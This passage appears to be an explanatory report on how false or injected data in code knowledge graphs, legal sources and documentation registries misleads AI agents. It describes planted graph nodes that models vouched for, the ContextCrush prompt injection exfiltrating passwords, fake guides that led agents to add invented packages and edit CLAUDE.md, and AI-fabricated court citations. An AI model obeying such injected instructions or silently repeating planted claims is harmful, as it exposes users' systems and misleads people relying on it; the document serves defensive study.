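Official records can also carry information that most write-ups lack, such as a notice that an entry has been rejected or replaced. Ahmed and colleagues found that large models used such information well when it was explicit. The models barely changed their answers when they were given the same outdated advice and only the date of the question changed. When the text also included the date the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A clear rejection notice could help an agent in the same way, but only after the curator discovers the problem, and someone who controls the record could remove the notice or add a false one.

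*Poisoned Playbooks* recommends seeking more evidence or asking a person when a decision depends on a single claim the agent can't check. If this advice were extended to official records, an agent wouldn't close a case just because one record lists the installed version as safe. Sending every such case to a person would overwhelm most security teams, so an operator might reserve human review for systems where a missed flaw would do the most damage.

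## An experiment with false entries in a company's code knowledge graph

Anyone could have published the false write-ups in *Poisoned Playbooks*. A company's internal map of its own software looks much safer because outsiders can't log in to it. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) added invented entries to such a map, with permission, and measured how AI agents responded to this kind of false data. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the team reported its findings through Microsoft's security response process.

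### How an agent reads a code graph

A code knowledge graph is a database that describes a large body of software. Each entry, called a node, stands for one item, such as a function (a named piece of code that does one job) or a package of code that other programs can use. Links between nodes record that one function calls another or that a project depends on a package. Nodes have properties, such as a file name or the date of the last security review. The graph in the experiment had about 42 million nodes.

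An agent would need a long time to read millions of lines of code and find every function that handles a user's input, but with a graph it can get the list from a single query. In the system the team studied, agents sent these queries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model wrote each query in Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j, and an MCP server passed it to the database and returned the matching nodes as structured text. As with a lookup by CVE number, a false node doesn't have to outrank genuine ones to be returned.

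### Why ordinary sessions could change the graph

The MCP server connected all users to the Neo4j database through one shared login that could read and write. Neo4j can give users different rights, but with the shared login, any logged-in session could add, change or delete nodes. Malware on an employee's computer may also be able to reuse login tokens stored there, which would give an outside attacker the same access.

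Operators can easily leave write access on by mistake. Neo4j's own MCP server gives agents a tool for writing to the database unless the operator turns on read-only mode, which is off by default. The documentation warns operators to use the writing tool only in development. Weak authentication also seems common. The security company Astrix (2025) analysed more than 5,200 public repositories and found that 53% of MCP servers relied on long-lived keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf. Those figures cover all kinds of MCP servers and don't show how many let an agent change a database.

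Companies usually guard their source code more carefully than the knowledge graph that describes it. A colleague reviews each code change, and the version history records who made it. Someone who edited the graph directly would avoid both the review and the record, even though agents use the graph as a description of the code.

### An input check that did not exist

The most worrying of the team's six scenarios involved SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and an unprotected program runs them. One defense is a function that checks the input first.

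The team added three nodes: a function that receives user requests, one that checks the input, and one that queries the database. Links between them described a safe path from the user to the database. The input check didn't exist in the real code. Before the change, an agent that looked for the first function found nothing and correctly answered that it couldn't confirm any input check. Afterwards, it followed the invented path and concluded that the risk of SQL injection "appears to be mitigated".

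In a follow-up, the agent also searched the company's work records, which didn't mention the check. It reasoned that people don't record every code change there and kept its conclusion.

The function that receives requests was also missing from the graph before the test, so the agent vouched for a path that the team had entirely made up. An attacker would probably prefer to make a real, vulnerable function look safe, but this scenario didn't test that.

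The five scenarios that added nodes needed only 19 in total, and the team deleted them all afterwards. In one of the scenarios that added no nodes, an agent recommended an invented version of a package as the latest release.

### What 269 out of 269 measures

For its main measurement, the team used a query tool that returned the same false path for every query, rather than the company's graph. It gave the tool to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran 30 trials with each. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the claim that the code was protected. The team then repeated the test with a real Neo4j database containing the false nodes and got consistent results. With the invented package version, the models accepted the false data in all 270 trials.

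The wording of the question explains part of this result. The team told each model to check the path in the graph and answer yes or no with a brief justification. When the team instead asked three of the models to analyse the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged and gave no verdict, so these lower figures don't mean that they recognised the forgery. The team argues that direct questions are more common in practice, but gives no usage data. The higher acceptance rate for direct questions is the relevant one for an automated check that must pass or fail each piece of code.

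The quality of the forgery also mattered. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each of three of the models accepted the tool's claim.

| Quality of the false entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable name, but a detail such as the file type is wrong | 32 | 30 | 15 |
| Correct naming and a mention of a well-known security organisation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
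| The same, with references to reviews and security tests | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The main test used the third level, which is fairly easy to reach because anyone who can read the graph can see how the company names things.

The team first classed six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers as mixed, then counted them as acceptances because all six accepted the claim and only added caveats. Under a strict count, which doesn't treat mixed answers as acceptances, the acceptance rate is 80% for that model and 98% (263 of 269) overall. The team says the table uses the strict count, but the 100% for Claude in the third row apparently includes mixed answers.

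The models did resist one kind of false entry. When the graph listed insecure code as the company's standard way of doing something, three models accepted it in only 0–20% of trials. They identified the code itself as dangerous, although they had no way to determine where it came from.

The experiment shows that if someone with write access plants a competent forgery and the agent has no other source, the forgery is likely to reach the final answer. It doesn't show that models are more gullible than people, because the team didn't test any people. A security analyst who saw only the same query results might also have answered yes, since nothing in them was visibly false.

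### Pasted text and tool results

GPT-5.1 accepted the false path in all 30 trials when the tool returned it, but in none of the 30 when the team pasted it into the prompt as text. The team's explanation is that models treat a tool's output as an observation but may treat pasted text as somebody's claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted the path almost every time in either form.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two versions differed in more than how the claim reached the model. The pasted version described the path in a sentence, while the tool returned structured data after the model had made its own query. GPT-5.1's response to pasted text also varied with the functions' names. In another set of trials, it accepted the pasted claim every time when the names began with a label marking them as a security test, and never when the names were realistic.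 One would expect such a label to make a model more suspicious, and the team doesn't explain why the opposite happened.

The team separated the factors only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, running ten trials of each of 16 combinations. The model accepted every pasted version and every structured tool result, but only 75% of plain-text tool results. Delivery through a tool therefore made no difference when the result was structured and reduced acceptance when it was plain text.

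Later studies also found that the route matters only in some settings. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave the newer Claude Opus 5 a false record of an item's colour code and asked for the code. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the record came from a tool, and in all 60 when it was ordinary text that the prompt had announced in advance. In earlier trials, Bronder had put the false code in a remark attributed to the model itself, and Claude never adopted it. Presenting a claim as a record to consult may therefore matter more than sending it through a tool.

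*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared false results returned by a tool with false results supplied by the user, across six models. The models adopted false search results 75% of the time from a tool and 77% of the time from the user. For false results from a program that does calculations, they did so 40% of the time from the tool and 2% from the user. Looking something up in a graph is more like searching than calculating, so GPT-5.1's reversal may not be typical. The team's advice to test agents with the tools they will have in service still makes sense, because GPT-5.1 would have passed as safe in a test with pasted text.

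### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the code graph experiment on newer models, but related tests suggest that the problem persists. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 search results containing plausible wrong answers, and each model adopted the wrong answer roughly half the time. Even when the models had answered a question correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer in 33–40% of cases.

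Those were general knowledge questions, so the models could often have relied on their training data. They would rarely have that protection with a company's private code, which is unlikely to be in that data.

Operators can't count on a warning either. Across the 14 models in the main study, only 4% of final answers that repeated a false result from a search or calculation included a warning about it. For one Gemini model, 63% of the available reasoning summaries for wrong search answers mentioned a conflict, but none of the matching final answers did.

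### Changing a genuine entry

The sixth scenario, in-place modification, used false data that changed only the properties of an existing function, so that it appeared to handle database queries safely and to have passed a security team review. Three models accepted in all 89 valid trials that SQL injection had been dealt with. When they also saw the function's earlier properties, they accepted it in 88 of 89 trials (97–100% depending on the model).

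For these trials, the team pasted the false properties into the prompt and asked for a conclusion, without altering a real entry in the company's graph. A smaller test delivered the false properties through a tool, with ten trials on each of three models, and also found 100% acceptance.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rejected the invented input check every time the team pasted it with realistic names, but both accepted the changed properties almost every time the team pasted them. The comparison is loose because the questions were worded differently, but it suggests that a false change to a real entry can succeed where a false new entry would not.

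Seeing the earlier version didn't help because a real repair would look the same. The January entry listed the function as unsafe and unreviewed, and the March entry listed it as safe and approved by the security team. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest also checking whether the source code changed, as it normally would in a real repair, but they have not tested this.

The earlier version of the graph was more useful against invented nodes. Agents saw that the input check had recently been absent and flagged it as suspicious. However, genuine new functions are also absent from earlier versions, and the team doesn't report how often agents would flag those.

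### Warnings to the agent

The team tried several defences on the same three models. All figures except those in the second row are percentages of trials with the invented input check.

| Defence and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning: model questioned false data | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| Generic warning: model questioned clean data | 100 | 97 | 73 |
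| Specific warning: model questioned false data | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Source code search: model still accepted the false claim | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The generic warning was a second message, sent after the model's first answer, asking it to reconsider whether its evidence was reliable. The models became suspicious of genuine data exactly as often as of false data, so the operator could not use their suspicion to tell the two apart.

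In the specific warning, the team named the invented function and asked the model whether an attacker could have planted it. This worked very well on false data from the tool, but the team reports no test on clean data. If a vague prompt makes a model doubt genuine entries, a specific one might well do the same. The defender would also have to know which entry to ask about, and could then look it up in the source code instead.

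Telling agents in advance to verify every tool result had no measurable effect. Verification prompts did work in *Poisoned Playbooks* when agents had source code to check, but in this experiment the graph was usually the only source.

The team also proposes showing agents who created each node and who last changed it. Simpler labels have had discouraging results in tests. Yang and colleagues found that marking a false search result as low reliability reduced adoption only from 75% to 70%. When Bronder added a wrapper that marked records as unchecked, Claude Opus 5 adopted false codes in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without the wrapper. It also gave the right code from only 3 of 12 correct records, down from 11. The wrapper changed several things at once, so the label may not be the cause. A program that rejected unsigned entries before they reached the model would not depend on how the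 model responds to labels.

### A second source

Giving the agent a tool to search the source code was more promising. The search showed that the input check didn't exist, and in most answers the agent then pointed out the contradiction or rejected the graph's claim. In the terms of *Poisoned Playbooks*, the search tool let the agent check a claim that it couldn't check before.

The test had only ten trials per model, and two of GPT-5-mini's failed. Ten trials with no acceptances are still compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 31%. Four of Claude's ten answers were mixed, and the team didn't count them as acceptances, although in the main test it had counted mixed answers that accepted the claim. If all four accepted the claim, Claude's rate would be 40% instead of zero.

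The second source also has to contradict the first. The agent that searched the company's work records found nothing and explained the absence away. A code search that returns a clear "not found" is stronger evidence than a missing work record, but a real search might return several similarly named functions and leave the agent unsure. Even after a clear "not found", the agents usually recommended further investigation, which someone still had to do.

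Other experiments support checking information against a second source, provided that source is accurate. When Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for looking up the colour codes, it used the tool in all 144 trials and always answered correctly. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents false results on questions about public data tables and then had them try again or review their work. The agents answered 47 or 48 of 48 questions correctly when the second attempt returned correct data, and none when it returned the same false data.

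A search tool might therefore add little protection if its index was built by the same import program as the graph. The agent should search the code directly. An attacker would then also have to plant something in the code, where reviewers might notice it.

### Read-only access and the import pipeline

The simplest defence is to stop agents' sessions from writing to the graph. This works with any model and causes no false alarms, and most agents that answer questions about code don't need to change the graph.

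Operators can block writes in both the MCP server and the database account it uses. In read-only mode, Neo4j's MCP server hides the writing tool and makes the reading tool reject any query that would change data. Neo4j's guide to running the server in production also recommends giving it a database account that can only read. This protects against more, because someone who steals a login that can write could connect to the database directly and avoid the server's restrictions.

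Neither measure protects the graph from its administrators or from the import pipeline, which needs write access to build the graph from the company's code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also looked at public documentation for Sourcegraph, a code search product, and its assistant Cody. They judged that someone with access to a company's build system could upload a false index that Cody would treat as authoritative, but they did not test this.

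A correctly working import program can also bring false source material into a graph. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested LightRAG, a program that builds a graph from documents automatically. An attack aimed at the graph made the system give the false answer to 22 of 150 target questions. The rate was much lower than in *Oracle Poisoning*, but the attacks and the scoring were very different.

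He then tried a filter that withheld passages from unregistered documents. To see what got past it, he left a genuine amendment off the register. Its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases he could measure, because LightRAG had copied it into the graph's descriptions without recording which document it came from. A code graph that doesn't record the source of each node could have the same weakness.

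Unlike the users of a public database, a company holds the code that its graph describes, so it could rebuild the graph from that code and compare the result with the live version. The comparison would reveal any node that someone had added by hand and any changed property that the import program normally takes from the code. It wouldn't expose a compromised import program, which could produce the same false entry both times, much as SolarWinds' build system turned clean source code into an altered product.

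## False and altered text in official legal and regulatory sources

A company can check its code graph against the code, but a law is the text itself, so readers can only compare one copy with another. They also need to know which copy is legally authoritative.

Three episodes from 2025 show how false or altered text gets into official sources. The first was an accident, the second was apparently government policy, and the third was mostly negligence. Nobody has shown that any of them was an attack on AI agents, but they indicate which changes people notice and which they miss.

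### The missing parts of Article I

The Library of Congress runs the Constitution Annotated, a website with the text of the US Constitution and essays on how courts have interpreted it. The site had almost 15 million visitors in fiscal year 2025. Between 4 and 6 August 2025, its text of Article I stopped partway through Section 8 and omitted Sections 9 and 10 entirely. Section 8 lists the powers of Congress, Section 9 restricts the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), and Section 10 limits the powers of the states.

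The Library's inspector general, Benoit (2026), in *Review of the August 2025 Constitution Annotated (CONAN) Website Display Error*, traced the gap to one missing tag. Staff write the site's content in XML, a format that uses tags to label each piece of text for the software. On 4 August a staff member added notes on recent Supreme Court decisions, and one link to an essay lacked the tag for its topic. The publishing software detected the error and did not process the rest of Article I. Staff saw that the page of annotations looked wrong and republished it, but the Constitution's text, on a separate page, stayed cut off.

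404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished* credits users of Lemmy, a discussion forum, with noticing that sections were missing from the Library of Congress's online Constitution. Someone alerted the Library on 5 August, and its technicians uploaded a corrected file. A faulty older version accidentally replaced it the next morning and again just after noon. Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025) reported that the text was back by about 2 p.m., and the Library closed the incident by 4:45.

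Benoit found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence. The review was informal, did not follow government auditing standards, and relied largely on the Library's own records and answers. But its technical explanation is convincing, because all the missing text came after the clause that the staff member had been annotating.

As at SolarWinds, the fault arose during publication, so a lawyer reviewing the new notes would not have caught it. An automatic comparison with the previous day's page would have revealed it, because the text of the Constitution hardly ever changes. Staff had a test server for previewing pages, but one staff member told the inspectors that it "crashes a lot" and didn't always match what the public would see.

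Putterman (2025) pointed out in *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website* that the omission did not change the law. The National Archives' copy stayed complete. An agent asked about habeas corpus would probably have known from its training data that Section 9 existed, but it would have no such knowledge of an obscure regulation. A missing passage is also harder to catch than a false one, because the agent has no suspicious sentence to check.

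### Relabelled health data

In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) examined whether US agencies had changed their public health datasets without telling anyone. According to The Journalist's Resource, they compared datasets available between January and March 2025 with archived versions.

Of the 232 datasets, 114 (49%) had substantial alterations, according to the passage quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data. In 106 of them, "sex" had replaced "gender". Only 15 of the 114 carried any record of the change, so a user who relied on the agencies' notices would have missed the other 99. The change log for one Department of Veterans Affairs dataset was still empty on 1 May. The edits also reached old data, such as figures on stroke deaths from 2015 to 2017.

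The agencies did not explain the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that officials were complying with President Trump's executive order, issued on his first day in office, for agencies to remove messages promoting "gender ideology". It is unclear whether anyone altered the numbers or only the labels (Euronews, 2025).

Changing a label alone can make a dataset inaccurate. Some people answer a survey differently depending on whether it asks about sex or gender. If a survey asked about gender but the published data now label the answers "sex", the data misdescribe what people were asked, and an agent will repeat the mistake. The study compared old and new versions, which can't show whether officials intended to mislead anyone, so it doesn't establish upstream poisoning.

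Defences that look for intruders can miss changes ordered by the agency itself, because the editor has permission to make them and the agency can sign the result. Outsiders could detect these edits only because someone had kept earlier copies.

### Invented cases in court orders

In many US courts, a lawyer for one side drafts a proposed order, which the judge can edit and sign. A party to the dispute can therefore introduce text into an official court document.

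A Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife had argued that her husband did not try hard enough to find her before the divorce case went ahead. The state's Court of Appeals reviewed the order in June 2025 in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). It noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

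The woman pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. The lawyer's reply did not address this and cited 15 cases, 11 of which were invented or had nothing to do with the argument. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most the law allows. It suspected that the lawyer had used AI, but did not determine who or what had put the two cases into the order.

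Less than three months later, another Georgia court made the same mistake in a murder case. A prosecutor had drafted most of the order denying the defendant a new trial, and nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor later admitted using AI software without checking the citations, and identified 12 more that were wrong. According to the opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia asked for an explanation in March 2026, six months after the trial court issued the order. In May it cancelled the order, suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, and barred the lawyers on both sides from drafting the replacement.

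Two federal judges issued faulty rulings after their staff used AI. In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for research on a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, and the court published an early draft by mistake on 30 June 2025. The judge explained in a letter that the intern had broken the rules of the judge's office and the law school, and that the draft had not gone through the usual checks (Neals, 2025).

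The draft misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and included quotations that the cited rulings did not contain. CorMedix's lawyers listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpted. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that lawyers in another lawsuit had already cited the ruling to support their case and planned to withdraw the citation.

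In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the order's mistakes, which included misquoting the state law and naming four people who do not appear in the case. The judge, Wingate (2025), replaced the order after three days and blamed the errors on the release of an unreviewed draft.

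Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked them to restore the originals to complete the record. Removal protects someone looking up the ruling for the first time, but an operator whose agent has already used the old version needs to know what was wrong with it. The corrected New Jersey opinion in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025) mentions the withdrawn draft in a one-sentence footnote that does not describe the errors. Keeping the original online under a prominent withdrawal notice would warn new readers and let operators check what their agents had used.

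In three of these four cases, the other side in the lawsuit raised the errors. A lawyer who has just lost has a strong reason to look up every case the judge cited and knows how to do it, but few databases have a reader like that. The murder case suggests that a court's safeguards can be slow even when someone has a strong reason to challenge an order, since the defendant had a life sentence.

### Official texts and convenient copies

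An agent can also get the law wrong without any tampering or misquotation, because the easiest copy to read is often unofficial.

US federal agencies publish new rules in the Federal Register, which appears each working day. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) arranges the rules in force by subject, and its official edition comes out once a year. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) adds amendments from the Register to the code every day. It is free and searchable, and an AI agent can look up a rule by its number, so it is an obvious choice for an operator who wants to give an agent access to federal rules.

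According to a banner above the rules on eCFR pages such as *Part 8—Code of Federal Regulations*, the eCFR is not an official legal edition. eCFR's *What is the legal status of this publication?* advises anyone doing legal research to check what they find against the official code and the Federal Register.

The eCFR can differ from the law in force even when everything works properly. It usually takes about two business days to include an amendment after the amendment takes effect, and it leaves out temporary rules that will last less than a year. It also includes some text that is not yet in effect, with a note at the end of the section giving the effective date. If the operator's index separates that text from its note, an agent could read a future rule as a current one.

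Other legal systems make similar distinctions.

| Law | Authoritative text | Convenient copy |
|---|---|---|
| US federal regulations | Official CFR and Federal Register | eCFR |
| Laws of US states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act | The edition that the state designates as official | Other websites' copies |
| EU legislation | Official Journal of the European Union | Consolidated versions on the EUR-Lex website |

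The EU's consolidated versions merge a law with its later amendments, as the eCFR does. They are much easier to read than the original law and its separate amendments, but they have no legal effect.

### A controlled drug and a missing amendment

On 15 January 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) added the stimulant 4-fluoroamphetamine to Schedule I, the most tightly controlled group of drugs in US law. From 17 February, anyone handling it had to register with the agency, and possessing any amount without authorisation was unlawful.

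Section 1308.11 of title 21 of the code lists the Schedule I drugs. The eCFR log of corrections shows an error there from 17 February to 6 April, or 48 days. To fix it, editors added a new paragraph to the list of stimulants and renumbered the six after it. The log doesn't name the drug, but the section, the starting date and the Federal Register page all match the 4-fluoroamphetamine rule. The eCFR had apparently left out that rule's amendment.

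Suppose that on 2 March an agent is checking orders for a university laboratory that wants to buy 4-fluoroamphetamine for research. The agent looks up section 1308.11 in the eCFR, does not find the drug listed, and approves the purchase. The laboratory might then possess a Schedule I drug illegally, although the correct rule had been public for more than six weeks. The agent could have found the rule by also searching the Federal Register for recent changes to the section.

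The eCFR might have been more helpful before the rule took effect. Its editors normally link to a coming amendment and remove the link on the effective date, when they update the text. If they handled the link as usual here, a reader would have seen it on 16 February but found neither the link nor the new entry on 2 March.

The log lists 40 corrections made between 7 January and 27 May 2026. The median error had lasted about 45 days, and seven had lasted more than a year, including three in a single list of trademark fees. The oldest, a mislabelled table, dated from July 2016. Many of the 40 errors are trivial. The log covers only the mistakes that the editors found, so it can't show how much of the code is wrong at any time. According to the eCFR guidance, it also leaves out mistakes by the agencies that write the rules.

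The log is useful for checking past decisions. The eCFR offers it as structured data with the section and dates of each error, so an operator could search for every decision that relied on section 1308.11 during those 48 days. But the agent couldn't have found this error in the log on 2 March, because nobody had corrected it yet.

An attacker with access to the publishing system could keep one amendment from reaching the eCFR. The old rule would stay in place, word for word as the government once published it, and anyone who noticed would probably take it for another of these ordinary delays.

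### What a signature on a law proves

Governments have developed ways to authenticate electronic laws, mostly to replace the assurance that official printed books used to provide. The US Government Publishing Office adds digital signatures to PDF files on its GovInfo site. Its software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. A reader's software can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file.

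The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a 2011 model law that California, Colorado and other states have adopted, requires the publisher of a state's official electronic legal texts to give users a way to confirm that their copy is unaltered. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes it has to prove otherwise. The act lets each state choose the technology.

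The EU made the electronic edition of its Official Journal the authentic one from 1 July 2013. Before then, only the printed edition had legal force. The electronic edition carries an electronic signature or seal, so a reader can check the legally binding text itself.

A signature belongs to a file, but an agent usually receives text that another program has extracted from the file. GPO explained on an archived help page that text copied from a signed PDF does not carry the signature. It also described a way to make a copy that users can annotate, which still displays the office's seal but no longer has a valid signature, so the seal alone is not proof of a valid signature. An operator therefore has to check the signature before extracting the text and record which signed file each passage came from.

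The official format of a legal text may also be harder for an agent to read than an unofficial one. For example, the web page for the Federal Register's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2025) directs readers to a PDF for the official electronic version.

That document also shows the limits of a signature, because it corrects a mistake in a rule that the Federal Register officially published in November 2024. The original instruction was to revise a table, when the agency had meant to add to it. Following the instruction literally would have replaced the existing table. A valid signature on the November file would have proved only that the mistake came from the government. GPO's *Digital Content Solutions* similarly assures users that content is official, complete and unaltered since GPO released it, but not that the text was correct when released.

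### Experiments with regulations and outdated advice

In He's experiment with construction regulations, text from an unregistered amendment usually got past the filter because the graph had not recorded where the text came from. A system that can't trace a sentence to its source document can't check that document's signature, and it can't reliably remove the sentence if a court cancels the order or an agency withdraws the rule it came from.

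Attackers may not need to write anything false, since outdated official advice also misled the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Stating when the advice stopped applying helped. Operators who use the eCFR could easily take a similar precaution by attaching the effective date to every passage of a regulation when they build the index, so that the agent sees it even if the original note was at the end of the section. This would help with rules that have not taken effect yet, but it would not have helped with 4-fluoroamphetamine, because the entry was missing and there was no passage to attach a date to.

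## Documentation registries that coding agents read

Programming documentation goes out of date much faster than law. A library's developers may rename or remove functions several times a year. Coding agents, which write and change software on a programmer's computer, may therefore call functions that no longer exist if they rely on their training data. Documentation registries try to fix this by collecting current documentation for many libraries and sending agents the relevant pages on request, usually through MCP.

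Package repositories such as npm, or PyPI for Python, distribute code, which security companies can scan for malware. A documentation registry distributes only text, but if a page lists a package as required, a coding agent may add it to the project's requirements, write code that uses it, and perhaps install it from the ordinary package repository. Scanning the documentation registry for malware would find nothing, because the page contains only text.

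Filtering out hidden instructions is also harder here because installation guides consist largely of commands, and a filter has to separate the harmful ones from the useful ones.

### ContextCrush

Context7, run by the company Upstash, is one of the most popular of these registries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million npm downloads. Anyone can submit a code repository or website for Context7 to turn into documentation.

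Whoever controls a library's source repository or website can also claim the library by placing a file there with a key from Context7. According to Context7's *Claim Your Library*, the owner can then attach up to 50 custom rules of 255 characters each. A typical rule might be never to write passwords into code. Context7's *Library Owners* explains that agents receive the rules as recommendations alongside the documentation.

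In February 2026 the security company Noma reported that Context7 passed these rules on unfiltered. Noma named the flaw ContextCrush. An attacker could claim a library of their own, write malicious rules for it, and wait for an agent to request its documentation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the agent could then send passwords from the programmer's configuration files to the attacker and delete files. The attacker needed no access to the victim's computer, because the agent already had it. This was prompt injection through the rules, so the documentation itself could have been accurate.

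Upstash was already filtering documentation at the time. Its *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published two months earlier, described a detection model that scanned each snippet before storing it. The custom rules were apparently a second write path that the scan didn't cover. Upstash published a fix on 23 February, according to Shmueli's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026). Owners can still attach rules. Context7 has also extended its screening of documentation. An early version of its *Prompt Injection Detection* said malware detection was coming "soon", and the current version describes a classifier that looks for injections and malware patterns and keeps flagged text out of the index.

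The CVE record for the flaw appeared on 18 August, almost six months after the fix, so an agent that checked the CVE list for problems with its own tools would have found nothing before then. The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw 6.4, or medium, assuming no harm to Context7 itself but serious harm to the systems connected to it. Neither the record nor VulnCheck's advisory includes the models involved or the number of runs, so although the attack route existed, it is unclear how often agents would have followed the malicious instructions.

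### A false dependency in Context Hub

The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub by asking whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. Context Hub soon held more than 1,000 documents. Anyone can propose a new document or an edit on GitHub, and agents can fetch it once a maintainer accepts it.

Mickey Shmueli tested the registry between 20 and 23 March 2026 with two fake guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each guide was mostly ordinary but listed an invented Python package as a requirement. Each also told the agent to record the package as a project standard in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Anthropic's coding agent reads when it starts work. Shmueli served the guides from a private copy of the registry and never submitted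 them to the real one.

Shmueli ran three Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, 80 times each. Each percentage in the table is out of the 40 runs for one combination of model and guide.

| Model and guide | Added the package to the project's requirements or code | Added it to the standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 100 | 90 | 0 |
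| Sonnet, Plaid | 53 | 58 | 48 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 35 | 58 | 48 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 38 | 23 |

Sonnet added the package to the project less often when it reasoned more, in 11 of 40 runs at the two higher effort settings compared with 24 of 40 at the two lower ones. In some runs it warned the user about the package and added it anyway.

Opus never put the package into a project, but with the Stripe guide it followed the instruction to record the package as a standard, editing the file in 5 of 20 runs at the lower reasoning settings and 10 of 20 at the higher ones. Programmers usually share this file with the rest of the project, so a weaker model could later read the entry as the team's own rule. However, each run started from a clean folder, so the test doesn't show whether a later session would install the package.

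The setup favoured the attacker because Shmueli told the agents to look things up in Context Hub before writing any code and to follow the setup steps they found. The test used only two guides, and Shmueli cautions that they differed in structure, so Opus's different results may not reflect how well it knew Stripe and Plaid. No agent installed anything harmful, because the packages didn't exist.

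The tests began after the stage at which a maintainer would have reviewed the guides, so they did not establish whether Context Hub would have accepted them. Shmueli argues that review was weak. Maintainers often accepted documentation within hours, and some accepted their own changes almost immediately, while three proposed security fixes had no reviews. A vulnerability report filed on 12 March had received no public reply. These are reasons for concern, although a quick review can still be careful. Shmueli found no fix in place by the end of the tests. He discloses that he develops a competing product that accepts no community documents.

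### Names that nobody had registered

Later in 2026, agents installed unknown packages inside real companies because of mistakes in official documentation. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a file that describes the site for AI agents. The company that owns the site controls the text, and agents read it without going through a registry.

Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports that an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, it found files that pointed to packages or domain names nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The data showed that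 coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had started installations. At least one site was already sending visitors to live malware.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* suggests innocent explanations, such as renamed packages, copying mistakes and text an AI model made up. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them do too (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*).

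An attacker who registers such a name can exploit the publisher's honest mistake without changing the documentation, so the file's checksum still matches and its edit history shows nothing suspicious.

Hidden instructions seem to be much rarer in these files than unregistered names, which the startup found on about 2% of the domains it scanned. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 files for blatant prompt injections and found four, including one that told the reader to become a catgirl. All four were apparently written by technically skilled people making a point. The two groups of sites are very different, and Common Crawl's search for telltale phrases would have missed subtler injections, but the gap is very large. Most of the unregistered names probably reach nobody, since 97% of llms.txt files were never requested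 in a study Common Crawl cites.

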